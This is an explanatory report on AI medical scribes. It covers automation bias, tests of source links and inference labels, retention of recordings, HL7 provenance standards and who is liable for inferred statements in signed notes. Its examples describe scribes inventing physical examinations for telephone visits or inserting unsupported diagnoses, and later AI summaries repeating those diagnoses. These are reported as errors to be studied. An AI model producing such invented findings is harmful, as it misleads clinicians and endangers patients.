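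Hospitals can easily measure how much clinicians edit, but this is a poor substitute for counting the errors they catch. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii who used Abridge's scribe for three months. The clinicians rated 494 notes and reported changing less than a quarter of the text in 83.6% of them, including 21.1% in which they changed nothing. A clinician may leave a note unchanged because it is correct or because she missed an error, and she may rewrite half of a correct note because she dislikes the style.

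Researchers studied automation bias, or overreliance on software, long before AI scribes existed. Roth and Ayers, citing a 2017 systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, say that checking automated output takes effort and is imperfect, and that omissions in fluent text may be harder to notice than false statements.

Wrong suggestions attributed to AI can mislead even experienced radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

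A scribe that is usually right could build trust in the same way. But rating a mammogram is a difficult judgment, and a doctor who remembers that she never examined the patient's neck should be harder to mislead about the exam. The result is more worrying for the assessment, where the draft may propose a diagnosis before she has settled on her own.

### Experiments with links and warnings

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested links between AI-written summaries and the medical notes they summarize. When a reader hovers over a phrase in the summary, the software highlights the matching passage in the note. They recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a patient and family advisory council, and 20 completed the study.

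Each reader answered four questions about summaries in which GPT-4 had made real errors, two with links and two without. A correct answer required choosing every right option from a list of five, so a guess would be right about 3% of the time. Readers answered 70% of the questions correctly with links and 12.5% without. They took 1.8 minutes per question with links and 2.9 without. When the summaries were accurate, readers scored 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

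This is a large effect, but the questions directed readers to the faulty part of the summary. A clinician reviewing a draft has no such questions and must decide which statements to check. When the participants read their own medical notes with the same software, only three followed every link, and two used the links mainly to check accuracy.

Without links, readers got seven out of eight questions wrong, but they weren't significantly less confident in their answers than when they had links. Asking clinicians whether they trust a feature is therefore a poor way to find out whether it works.

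Some of GPT-4's errors were extrapolations, claims that the note didn't state but that weren't necessarily false. These resemble a scribe's inferences, but the published results don't separate them from contradictions. Experts checked 159 source links and rated 129 completely correct, 12 wrong and 18 slightly off in meaning. One of the 18 connected "sore throat and cough" to a diagnosis of rhinopharyngitis, an inflammation of the nose and throat that often, but not always, causes both symptoms. The summary had inferred the symptoms from the diagnosis, and the link alone wouldn't have revealed that.

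*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning that is closer to a label for inferred statements. InkSync, the text editor in the study, warns the writer when a language model's suggested edit would add information that isn't in the document. It also offers search queries for checking the new information. Office workers used it to customise emails, and the researchers arranged for about half of the suggestions to be false.

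Participants kept 43.5% of the false suggestions out of their emails with the warnings, compared with 23.4% without them. The paper's introduction describes this as a 44% reduction in the inaccurate edits that people accepted, but the share accepted fell from 76.6% to 56.5%, a reduction of about a quarter. Adding a separate audit, in which a reader could trace all the AI-written text in the finished email, brought the share prevented or detected to 73%, but few clinics could afford a second reader for every note.

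Three clinicians tested *CARE* (2026), software that flags possible omissions and hallucinations in medical summaries. The clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, compared summaries with their sources and highlighted important sentences that were missing. They found 50.4% of the omissions without flags. With flags, the reported figure was 79.0%, but this includes omissions that the software flagged and the clinicians ignored. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With only three readers, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

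### Fourteen marks or four

The number of marks in a note depends heavily on the rule for placing them. Augnito's literal judge flagged 35.2% of claims, and its more generous judge flagged 9.1%. Rounded down and applied to a note of 40 statements, these rates give:

40 × 0.35 = 14 marks

40 × 0.09 = 3.6, or about 4 marks

The first rule also flags harmless rewordings, and the second leaves reasonable inferences unmarked, so neither is right for labelling inferences. A system that labelled inferences but not rewordings would probably produce a number between the two rules' results.

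What a mark is worth to a busy clinician depends on how often it leads her to an error:

share of marks that find an error = wrong statements marked ÷ all statements marked

Suppose two of the 40 statements are wrong. If the software marked statements at random, an average of 5% of its marks would fall on errors, however many it made. A useful system has to place a much larger share of its marks on errors.

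| Statements marked | Wrong statements among them | Share of marks that find an error | Errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 14% | 0 |
| 14 | 1 | 7% | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 2 |

Marking fourteen statements and catching one of the two errors is barely better than marking statements at random. Marking only four can be far more informative, but it is more likely to miss an error.

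Real notes may contain fewer errors than this. Fox and colleagues estimate that their audit found about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes, or 0.47 per note. Even if software could mark every one of these errors, a clinician would have to check about 30 marks to find one error at 14 marks per note, or eight or nine at four marks per note. Many of the errors were omissions, which can't be marked, so the true numbers would be higher. However, the audit used a strict standard of proof, and grouping its findings differently gives up to 529 errors, which would roughly halve the number of marks per error.

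These calculations treat a mark on a correct statement as wasted effort, which is too strict for inferences, because an "inferred" label can be accurate even when the statement is correct. If the doctor did think that lisinopril caused the cough, she can confirm the sentence from memory in a second, without opening a link. That is a reason to accept more than four marks. But a clinician who confirms 30 inferences for every one she corrects may start confirming them without thinking. It would make sense to start by marking inferred diagnoses, examination findings and treatments, where a mistake is most likely to affect care.

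### What could go wrong with marks

Clinicians may ignore source links and labels. The InkSync and *CARE* results both suggest that showing a warning is much easier than getting somebody to act on it. Developers could require clinicians to click on every inferred statement before signing, but a click doesn't prove that the clinician considered the statement. Some evidence supports a better remedy, which is to show marks that are usually worth reading. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with prescribing software that found a "dramatic reduction" in errors when the alerts were correct.

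The same experiment supports a more serious objection, that clinicians will trust unmarked text too much. Participants missed prescribing errors that the software did not flag and followed alerts that were clinically wrong. Clinicians reading a labeled draft could similarly miss errors in unlabeled statements and trust labels that are wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues raise a similar concern about incorrect links.

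Clinicians already miss many errors in unmarked drafts, though, so the question is whether labels prevent more errors than they cause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that clinicians catch 30% of errors in a plain draft. With labels, they catch 60% of the errors in marked statements but only 20% of those in the rest. If *m* is the share of errors in marked statements, labels help when:

0.6*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*) > 0.3

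Under these assumptions, labels do more good than harm if more than a quarter of the errors are in marked statements (*m* > 0.25). They would do harm in notes where nearly all the errors were omissions or misheard words.

Checking may also use up the time the scribe saves. Among the frequent users in Harvey and colleagues' study, time on notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, a saving of about 90 seconds. Checking 14 marks at six and a half seconds each would use all of it, while a clinician with only four marks could spend about 23 seconds on each. For comparison, the experts who validated material for the *Traceable Text* study needed 10 to 25 minutes for a 150-word summary and its 300-word source, although they also checked the links and proposed corrections.

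The extra time may be smaller than this suggests, because the 5.63 minutes already include some checking, and links could replace a slower search through the transcript. Readers in the *Traceable Text* experiment were faster with links. Even without labels, an accurate draft doesn't necessarily save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8.3% of the content of 24 AI-drafted reports but perceived no significant time saving, because they were still responsible for checking everything. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing AI-drafted replies to patients may take longer than writing replies from scratch.

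The objections about time and trust are hard to answer together. Labels save the most time if clinicians read the unmarked text quickly, but quick reading makes them more likely to miss errors in it. A vendor that advertises faster review should therefore also report how many errors in unmarked text its users catch.

### Giving the scribe less to infer

Clinicians and developers can also reduce how many inferences need labels. Roth and Ayers recommend several ways to do this, and other developers have built software that prompts the clinician for missing facts.

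| Approach | Effect on the inference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the field blank | The draft contains a visible gap instead | The clinician has to fill it in |
| Ask the clinician | Her answer replaces it | Interruptions, and a leading question may suggest the answer |
| Speak findings and conclusions aloud | The scribe can transcribe them | Some findings may upset the patient or damage rapport |
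| Write down observations before reading the draft | The clinician has her own account to compare with it | Extra time, and a habit that is easy to drop on a busy day |

A blank field is easier for the clinician to catch than a false finding, because she can see a gap at a glance but has to recognise that a finding is wrong. Questions work well for a few important facts that only she knows. If the software asked about every uncertain phrase, it would have the same problem as a draft with 14 marks.

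Speaking aloud suits the assessment and plan better than sensitive observations, which the clinician can write down instead.

Writing first is the only one of the four aimed directly at the problem in the mammogram experiment. A clinician has usually read a diagnosis by the time she sees the label "inferred" beside it. Adding her own observations afterwards gives the scribe better information, but as Roth and Ayers point out, she is still reviewing a draft that the software finished first. They advise clinicians to note an independent impression before reading the AI's assessment. That is sensible, but nobody has shown that it makes notes more accurate.

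Peter Schilling, an orthopaedic surgeon at Dartmouth, told AAOS Now in 2026 that he rarely lets residents use an AI scribe because he worries about their ability to learn and synthesise. His colleague Brandon Hill, a machine learning scientist, thinks software that indicates when its confidence is low may help keep users' brains engaged. If he is right, labelling inferences would be one way to keep clinicians engaged.

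### A trial that would test the labels

Raka and colleagues propose training young doctors by having them conduct simulated visits and then correct AI-drafted notes with planted errors. Researchers could use the same set-up to test labels. Practising clinicians would see actors playing patients, so that they had their own memories of each visit, and would review the drafts a few hours later, as many do in practice.

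The researchers would randomly assign each draft to one of three versions: plain text, text with source links, or text with links and labels on inferred statements. A fourth version, with the same number of labels placed at random, would show whether the labels help because they identify inferred statements or only because they make clinicians read more slowly.

Some drafts would contain a wrong inference, such as a cause for the cough that the doctor had not settled on. Others would contain a correct inference, a false statement without a label, or an omission. The researchers would use the signed notes to count how many wrong inferences the clinicians corrected and how many correct ones they needlessly removed, and to check whether they missed more of the unlabelled errors. They would also record how long the reviews took and ask the clinicians how thorough they thought their review had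 been.

Most of the drafts should contain no planted error. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and readers who meet errors that often may become more suspicious than a clinician would be in practice. Rare errors make the trial larger, but still manageable. Suppose that clinicians correct 30% of wrong inferences without labels and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each version needs about:

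(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90 wrong inferences

If one draft in three contains a wrong inference, that means 270 drafts per version, or nine for each of 30 clinicians. The real number would be somewhat higher because reviews by the same clinician are not independent.

A simulation can't show whether clinicians still read the labels after six months. To find that out, researchers would have to introduce labels in some clinics before others and have independent reviewers compare samples of the signed notes with the recordings. The reviewers would also need to ask the clinicians about unspoken diagnoses soon after each visit, since the recordings can't show whether the AI inferred those diagnoses correctly.

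## What happens to source information after the note is signed?

In many clinics, the source links and the recording stay in the scribe's software, and only the text of the note enters the patient's record. A doctor who opens the note next year will read "The cough is a side effect of lisinopril" with no sign that a model inferred it, unless the clinician has rewritten the sentence.

Copying and pasting a note into the record system can lose the links between its statements and their sources, but a direct connection doesn't necessarily carry more information. The *US Core Implementation Guide*, from the international health-data standards organisation HL7, describes how American software can file a note. The software sends the note's type, author and date, with the text in an attachment, typically plain text or a PDF. The guidance is optional and excludes the drafting stage of AI scribes,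 when the links exist.

Slides from DCRI (2025) show the usual sequence in a multi-site study of a scribe. Clinicians could read the transcript or hear the audio in an online portal while they edited the draft. The text then went into a template in the record, and the system erased the recordings and transcripts.

### When the clinician edits a labelled sentence

Suppose the draft about the cough did arrive with labels, and the doctor changes "three weeks" to "four weeks". The source link still leads to the patient saying three. Whether the doctor learned something after the visit or mistyped, the label "patient's words" is now wrong. The software should replace it with "entered by the clinician" and keep the old link for comparison.

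If the clinician softens the causal claim to "Cough possibly due to lisinopril", she has evidently thought about it. An accurate label would name both the model, which generated the original claim, and the clinician, who adopted a weaker version. Dragon Copilot's marking can't do this because it disappears from the whole section at the first edit.

The hardest case is a statement the clinician leaves unchanged. Signing the note makes her responsible for the statement but doesn't show that she considered it. Software that changed every "inferred" label to "confirmed by clinician" at signing would overstate how much she had checked. It would be safer to keep the original label and record a confirmation only when she confirms that particular statement.

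### How long recordings and transcripts last

Retention periods for source information range from minutes to forever. The table draws on patient information from UCSF Health, UC Davis Health (*Clinical Note-Taking Technology*) and the medical group CPCMG, and on product documentation from Microsoft, EverHealth, Jane (*AI Scribe*) and Athelas (*scribe retention policy*).

| Organisation | Material | Retention period |
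|---|---|---|
| EverHealth | Audio | Until the clinician finalises the note |
| UCSF Health | Recordings | At most 30 days |
| UC Davis Health | Recordings made with Abridge | 30 days |
| CPCMG | Audio and transcripts made with Abridge | 30 days |
| Microsoft (Dragon Copilot) | Audio and transcripts | Up to 90 days |
| Jane | Recordings | The clinic chooses: until the draft is ready, a set number of days, or indefinitely |
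| Athelas | All scribe data | Indefinitely, unless the clinic sets a limit of one day or more |

Most American institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, and many never receive the audio, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog post about a *New England Journal of Medicine* article. Even when data is stored, clinicians can't always access it. According to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*, data is stored for up to 90 days, but nurses can't play the audio.

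A 30-day limit on keeping source information can expire before a medical question is settled. The doctor in the cough example asked the patient to come back in a month. If the patient returns on day 31 still coughing, a clinic with that limit can no longer check whether anyone blamed the lisinopril at the first visit.

Organisations have reasons to delete recordings, including privacy and the chance that a recording will become evidence in a lawsuit. But a label could quote the few words a statement depends on, such as "the new blood pressure tablet", and remain useful after the recording is gone. The reader would have to trust that the quotation was accurate and that nothing else in the visit contradicted it.

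### What happened with copied text

Clinicians were filling notes with text of unclear origin long before AI scribes. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017), by Wang and colleagues, analysed 23,630 progress notes (regular updates on hospital patients) written by 460 doctors and medical students at UCSF Medical Center. An upgrade to the hospital's Epic records software had started to log the origin of every character. Healthcare IT News' *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows* reports that 18% of the text was typed. Another 46% was copied, for instance from an earlier note, and 36% was imported from templates or from data such as laboratory results.

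The record system already had source information for every letter, but hid it unless clinicians chose to see it. Wang and colleagues hoped that developers would make copied and imported text easy to see while clinicians were writing a note, without storing that text in the final version. Geisinger, an American health system, instead barred its staff from copying free text without giving the original author, date and time.

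Copying continued to grow in at least one hospital. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit that used Epic. By then Epic sorted characters into 12 source categories and could highlight copied passages. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) nevertheless rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Senior doctors' notes showed no such increase in copying.

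A reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 of the residents' notes with prescriptions, test reports and other records, and found errors in 149 of the notes (86%). Copying may not have caused all of these errors. Most were omissions, and outdated statements were the only type of error that was more common in notes with a larger share of copied text. The copied physical examinations are closer to the problem with AI scribes, because in 18 notes (10%) the entire examination section came from another author, and a reader would have credited the findings to a doctor who hadn't written them.

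This history is a poor test of visible labels, because clinicians had to look for the source information. It does show that logging sources alone doesn't stop people from copying. Grattan and colleagues say that bans on copying have reduced hospital readmissions but haven't been a lasting solution.

Epic's categories also describe how text entered the note, not what it is based on. Under the 2017 study's definitions, all of a pasted AI draft would probably count as copied, including the patient's words and the model's inferences.

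### What the data standards can carry

HL7's main modern standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), divides health data into units called resources, such as a test result, a prescription or a document. One type of resource, Provenance, records who or what produced another resource, when, and from which material.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* applies this to AI. Its November 2026 build, which HL7 has marked for trial use and not yet officially published, has two levels. Software must attach the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") to any resource that AI has influenced. It may also add a Provenance record with details of the model, its instructions, the patient data it received and the people who checked the result. The guide doesn't cover detecting AI use, so it relies on the software that produces the data to declare that AI was used.

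Like Dragon Copilot's colour marking, the AIAST code can't distinguish transcribed statements from inferred ones. It also doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the content. HL7's January 2026 ballot draft included a code for clinician review, "Clinician Asserted from AI Reported", but HL7 has since removed it along with other experimental codes. The Provenance record can still name a clinician as the verifier.

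For "The cough is a side effect of lisinopril", a full record might contain the following.

| Information | Content | Place in HL7's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Statement described | The sentence, stored as a comment on the patient's cough | `target` |
| Time | When the scribe wrote it | `occurred` |
| AI involvement | AIAST | `reason` |
| Writer | The scribe, with its model and version | `agent`, as author |
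| Reviewer | The doctor, if she confirmed this sentence | `agent`, as verifier |
| Material the model received | The transcript and the medication list | `entity` |
| Certainty | Probable | An optional extension |
| Kind of statement | Inferred | None described |
| Supporting passages | "The new blood pressure tablet"; the doctor suggesting a different one; lisinopril's starting date | None described |
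| Added premise | Lisinopril often causes a dry cough | None described |

The guide covers the circumstances in which a note was written well, but it hardly covers the reasoning behind the note. Its list of inputs doesn't show which passages support a particular sentence, because the model received the same transcript and medication list for every sentence in the draft. Developers could add the missing items as custom extensions, but other companies' software wouldn't be able to interpret them.

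HL7's examples also differ on who counts as the author. One lists the AI system as the author and a human as the verifier. *Provenance AI Authored Element*, which describes text about follow-up after an appendix operation, lists the clinician as the author and the AI as the "informant", a role that sounds more like a patient's or relative's. The first arrangement is clearer for an inferred statement because readers need to know that the conclusion started with the software.

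### Do the standards reach single sentences?

Labels and Provenance records can apply to single elements, meaning individual fields in a resource. If a field contains only one sentence, as the follow-up text might, a label or Provenance record can apply to that sentence alone. But when software files a whole note as one attachment, a label on that attachment covers both the patient's words and the model's inferences.

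To label individual sentences, the software would have to store the note as formatted text and give each sentence an identifier. An extension described in HL7's *StructureDefinition textLink* can connect a sentence to a data element, and a Provenance record could then describe that element. The AI guide doesn't combine these pieces into a method for labelling sentences in a note. The next hospital's software would also have to display the labels. Under the guide, a receiving system must recognise the AIAST code but can ignore Provenance.

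Corrections have a similar weakness. If the doctor later decides that lisinopril wasn't to blame, her software can file a new note marked as replacing the old one. HL7 leaves the handling of that relationship to each record system, so the earlier note may remain visible to the next reader.

### Later AI summaries repeat unsupported diagnoses

The next reader of a signed note may be another language model. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), a November study led by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested what happens when an AI-written note mentions a diagnosis without good grounds. In the study's example, a doctor writes that a cancer's return is "unlikely" only because the patient keeps asking about it. An AI tool might then list the cancer's return as a differential diagnosis, a condition that doctors are still considering.

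The researchers used hospital records from MIMIC-III, the same collection that VeriFact's developers used. For each patient, they chose a diagnosis that appeared to be absent from the record. A language model rephrased a passage from one note, then wrote a second version adding the diagnosis as an unconfirmed possibility. Another model, the reader, summarized the hospital stay from each version of the record. The researchers counted the diagnosis as carried over if it appeared only in the summary of the altered record.

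| Test | Related diagnoses carried over | Unrelated diagnoses carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Five other readers | 5.8% to 31.2% | 2.5% to 23.9% |
| Main reader, insertions by a second model | 10.2% | 8.3% |

"Related" diagnoses often accompany the patient's main illness, and "unrelated" ones rarely do. The difference between 24.6% and 16.1% could be due to chance. The second model usually added five or six words, compared with about 16 for the first, which may explain why fewer of its insertions reappeared.

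The readers nearly always kept the hedge, and at most 0.6% of the summaries turned a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one. They had been instructed to write only what the notes supported and to preserve any uncertainty. The two readers with the highest accuracy ratings carried over the most, perhaps because they reproduced the record more fully. A checker that treats the chart as true would also approve the repeated diagnosis, and the study's general quality scores hardly changed.

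A hedged diagnosis can still affect care. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. He judged only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those had carried over into the summaries, and he thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change treatment. The team had used billing codes and a search for the condition's name to confirm that a diagnosis was absent, so the main percentages include some diagnoses that were reasonable for the patient.

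The rates also may not apply to current clinics. MIMIC-III predates AI-written notes, and the insertions were synthetic. About 95% of the main model's insertions used the formal title from the coding system, which clinicians seldom write. The readers were open-weight models that the researchers could run locally, and the strongest commercial models might behave differently. Every insertion was hedged, so the study didn't test how often a later summary would repeat an unhedged claim like the sample note's "peptic ulcer disease."

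In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the records. When these made up half the text, the main reader's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied human text. The effect is modest, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. Having AI reword the copied notes without changing their content made almost no difference, so the harm came from the AI summaries' content, not their style. If those summaries had an AIAST label, later software could skip them and read the original notes, though the researchers didn't test this.

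## Who is legally responsible for an inferred statement in a signed note?

The clinician who signs a note is generally responsible for everything in it, including statements the AI scribe inferred. A hospital or vendor may share liability if a patient is harmed. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, and rulings on false statements in AI-drafted notes are hard to find. Most of what follows therefore relies on older rules about medical records and on how lawyers, insurers and regulators have applied them to AI scribes.

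### What a signature means

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the person responsible for a hospital service to authenticate the entries about that service in the patient's record. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programme for older Americans, has its own rules for notes that support a claim for payment. Its *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". If a scribe wrote the entry, the clinician signs it to authenticate both the document and the care, and doesn't have to record who wrote it.

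In July 2025, CMS clarified that the signature requirement also covers records transcribed by AI, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*. *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, from the Medicare claims processor Noridian, explains that a clinician who signs a scribe's note affirms that it adequately documents the care.

These rules treat an AI scribe like a person taking dictation. They make no exception for statements the scribe inferred, and they don't require the note to mark those statements.

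The effect of signing a note depends on what the AI inferred. If the doctor agrees that lisinopril caused the cough, that diagnosis becomes her opinion when she signs, even if the AI suggested it first. But if the note describes an examination that never took place, she has signed a false statement.

Advice in other countries is similar. Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, tells them they are responsible for ensuring that AI-produced notes accurately reflect the consultation and omit nothing relevant. Its counterpart, the Canadian Medical Protective Association, also advises doctors to check AI-drafted notes for accuracy.

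Australian advice is the most explicit that responsibility rests with the clinician. McDonald's *Lost in 'transcription'* (2026), written for the defence organisation MDA National, says that once a note enters the record, the clinician is treated as having reviewed and approved it, even if she never checked it. *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025), from the New South Wales regulator HPCA, calls checking every note a legal and professional responsibility and tells doctors, "You, and only you, are responsible for your records." It also advises against using scribes to make diagnoses, so a doctor who signs an inferred diagnosis without considering it would be ignoring both pieces of advice.

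McDonald illustrates the problem with the example of Anna, a patient who has calf pain eight weeks after knee surgery. The doctor measures her left calf as more than 3.5 cm larger than the right and treats her for a likely blood clot. The scribe's note lists the measurement under Subjective, as something Anna reported. The measurement also appears under Examination, so a reader could probably work out who took it. But Anna later complains to Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health professionals, and the doctor has to defend the care with a note that gives two different sources for the main finding.

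### A telephone visit with an examination in the note

Fox and colleagues found invented examinations in notes from ten telephone consultations. None of those involved a lawsuit, so the following case is hypothetical.

A man phones his doctor about an aching calf. She asks whether it is swollen, and he says he doesn't think so. The AI scribe writes "Calf soft, no swelling or tenderness" under Examination, and the doctor signs the note. Three days later the pain is worse and he phones again. Her colleague reads the note, assumes she examined the leg, and doesn't order a scan. The man has a blood clot, which travels to his lungs.

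**Negligence.** A patient suing for malpractice in the United States generally has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach injured him, and that he suffered damage the law recognises. Unutzer writes in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* that American courts have recognised a duty to keep competent medical records. It would be hard to argue that a competent record can include an examination nobody performed.

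Causation would be harder to prove. The man's lawyer would have to show that the colleague would have acted differently if the note had said "not examined". If the colleague would have given the same advice anyway, the false note didn't cause the injury. The colleague may also be at fault for not examining a leg that was getting worse. The man could separately argue that his own doctor should have seen him in person, a claim that doesn't depend on the scribe.

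Unutzer considers the risk from any single note low, because the AI must make a significant error, the doctor must miss it, the note must fall below the standard of care, and the error must harm the patient. But a busy doctor signs thousands of notes a year, and the risk is higher where patients see many clinicians, who depend on each other's notes.

Courts in Britain, Canada and Australia ask broadly the same questions. Australian doctors also have a "peer professional practice" defence, which the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *AI in healthcare* discusses. It can protect a doctor who did what her peers widely accept as competent. She might argue that most of her colleagues also sign drafts after a quick look, but this seems unlikely to succeed because regulators tell all doctors to check every note.

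A regulator can take disciplinary action on a complaint even if nobody was injured. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that a patient agreed to AI transcription and then found a false claim about drug use in a medical letter. She complained, and her urologist apologised in writing, according to an ABC News story reposted by the forum user sem. Ahpra told ABC that clinicians must always check all of a scribe's output.

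In the telephone case, a regulator would probably want to know whether the doctor overlooked one sentence, regularly signed notes without reading them, or noticed the mention of an examination and left it in. Knowingly leaving it in is dishonest, and no software vendor could share the blame for that.

*Trust, But Verify!*, UTHealth Houston's guide for medical record auditors, describes a scribe adding a normal heart examination to the note for a routine visit. Besides the inaccuracy, the guide lists the risks that the note may seem to justify a higher charge and that the doctor has attested to something untrue.

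However, the false examination may not change the bill. The billing code for an American office visit depends mainly on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent, and the extent of the examination isn't critical, according to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026). Its writer had found that the template-based notes of his wife's visits recorded examinations that never happened. An invented diagnosis could affect the bill more, because it can make the doctor's decisions look more complex.

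*Charting with AI*, by the American law firm Parsons Behle, warns that documentation errors in Medicare claims can also lead to liability under the False Claims Act. That law covers people who knowingly submit false claims, including those who recklessly disregard whether a claim is true. One overlooked sentence is unlikely to meet that standard. A doctor who signed hundreds of notes recording physical examinations for telephone visits would be at greater risk, especially since an auditor could find them by searching for telephone visits with physical findings.

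According to *Is AI A-OK?*, Australian courts often prefer a GP's account of a disputed consultation when the medical record supports it. The falsely recorded examination might therefore help the doctor at first by making her care look more thorough than it was.

It would stop helping as soon as the man's lawyer produced the telephone record. In *The hidden liability of ambient AI*, from Becker's ASC, a doctor named Daniels imagines a cross-examination in which a doctor blames an absurd statement on AI, and the lawyer asks what else in the note AI wrote that isn't true. After such an exchange, the court may also doubt the correct parts of the note, such as her advice to call back if the pain got worse.

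A defective note can also hurt a doctor whose care was sound. Roth and Ayers describe a psychiatrist who assesses a patient's suicide risk thoroughly but signs an AI-drafted note that doesn't reflect the assessment. If the patient later dies by suicide, the psychiatrist may face liability because the record doesn't show how thorough the assessment was.

### When hospitals and vendors share liability

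In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside health care. Courts didn't seem to distinguish AI from older software, so decisions about older software are a reasonable guide to how courts might treat an AI scribe.

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, physicians relied on screening software that classified a young adult's heart as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial but dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence made physicians responsible for the final decision. A scribe vendor whose contract requires clinicians to review every draft could try the same defence.

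The patient's side did better in *Lowe v. Cerner*, where the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The man with the blood clot could similarly argue that a scribe misleads doctors if it puts a patient's guess about his own leg under Examination.

He would still have to identify a specific flaw in the design, because Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggle when they can show only that software made an error. Most American states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available. Heidi Health's flag for inferred statements could serve as an example. A vendor without such a flag could correctly reply that no trial has yet shown that labels help clinicians catch errors in scribe notes.

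Hospitals have their own duties, including validating the tool, training staff, arranging consent and auditing the results (Medical Economics, 2025). Workload could matter too. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) warn in *Beyond human ears* that health systems may expect doctors to see more patients because a scribe saves them time. A hospital that did this and left no time for review would find it harder to blame an error entirely on the doctor who missed it. Employers are also often liable for their employees' negligence, so the patient may be able to sue the hospital even if the mistake was entirely the doctor's.

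Contracts can shift the cost of errors between the hospital and the vendor. Mello and Guha recommend indemnity clauses, under which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. For instance, the vendor could pay for errors in the AI's output and the hospital for errors caused by misuse or poor installation. That division would not clearly cover an examination that the AI invented and a doctor approved, so a good contract would need to specify who pays in that case.

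It is hard to know what scribe contracts usually provide because, as *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes, indemnity clauses are confidential and specific to each customer. Mello and Guha thought in 2024 that hospitals could bargain for good terms because so many developers wanted their business. A doctor in a small practice has less leverage. The psychiatrist Erin Silvertooth, who describes clicking "I agree" on an update to a clinical tool, thinks liability falls on doctors rather than the vendor (*Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, 2026). Whatever a contract provides, the patient didn't sign it and can still sue the doctor.

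### Is it fair to put the whole duty on the reviewer?

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that when a partly automated system fails, the nearest person may bear most of the blame. They worry that clinicians will be held liable for errors they have limited control over. Many doctors who use AI scribes are in roughly this position. They often didn't choose the product, can't see how it produced a sentence, and may have only a few minutes to review a draft. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* adds that clinicians aren't trained as fact-checkers and are prone to trusting software too much.

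The best argument for the current rule is that the clinician was at the visit. Only she and the patient know whether she examined the patient's leg, for example, and the vendor could find out only by asking her. If she weren't responsible for the note, later readers would have a record nobody had vouched for. Most of the hospital informatics chiefs Becker's interviewed also regard the clinician as the final checkpoint, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Who owns ambient AI documentation errors?* (2026).

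This argument works well for an invented examination, which the doctor can recognise as false by reading the sentence. It is weaker for a dose the scribe took from an outdated chart entry, or for something the draft left out. The argument also justifies requiring the clinician to review the note, but not exempting the vendor from liability. Mello and Guha's own framework for judging risk includes the chance that somebody will catch an error in time. That chance depends on how much time reviewers have, which hospitals largely control, and on how much of the tool's workings they can see on the screen, which vendors control.

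Some organisations therefore want to divide the responsibility. *Off the Record*, by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, calls for vendors, practices and clinicians to share accountability. Topaz and colleagues report that the surgeons' college in Australia has asked for changes to civil liability law to clarify who is responsible for harm from AI. Under either proposal, doctors could still have a duty to read the notes they sign.

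### Do labels protect the signer or expose her?

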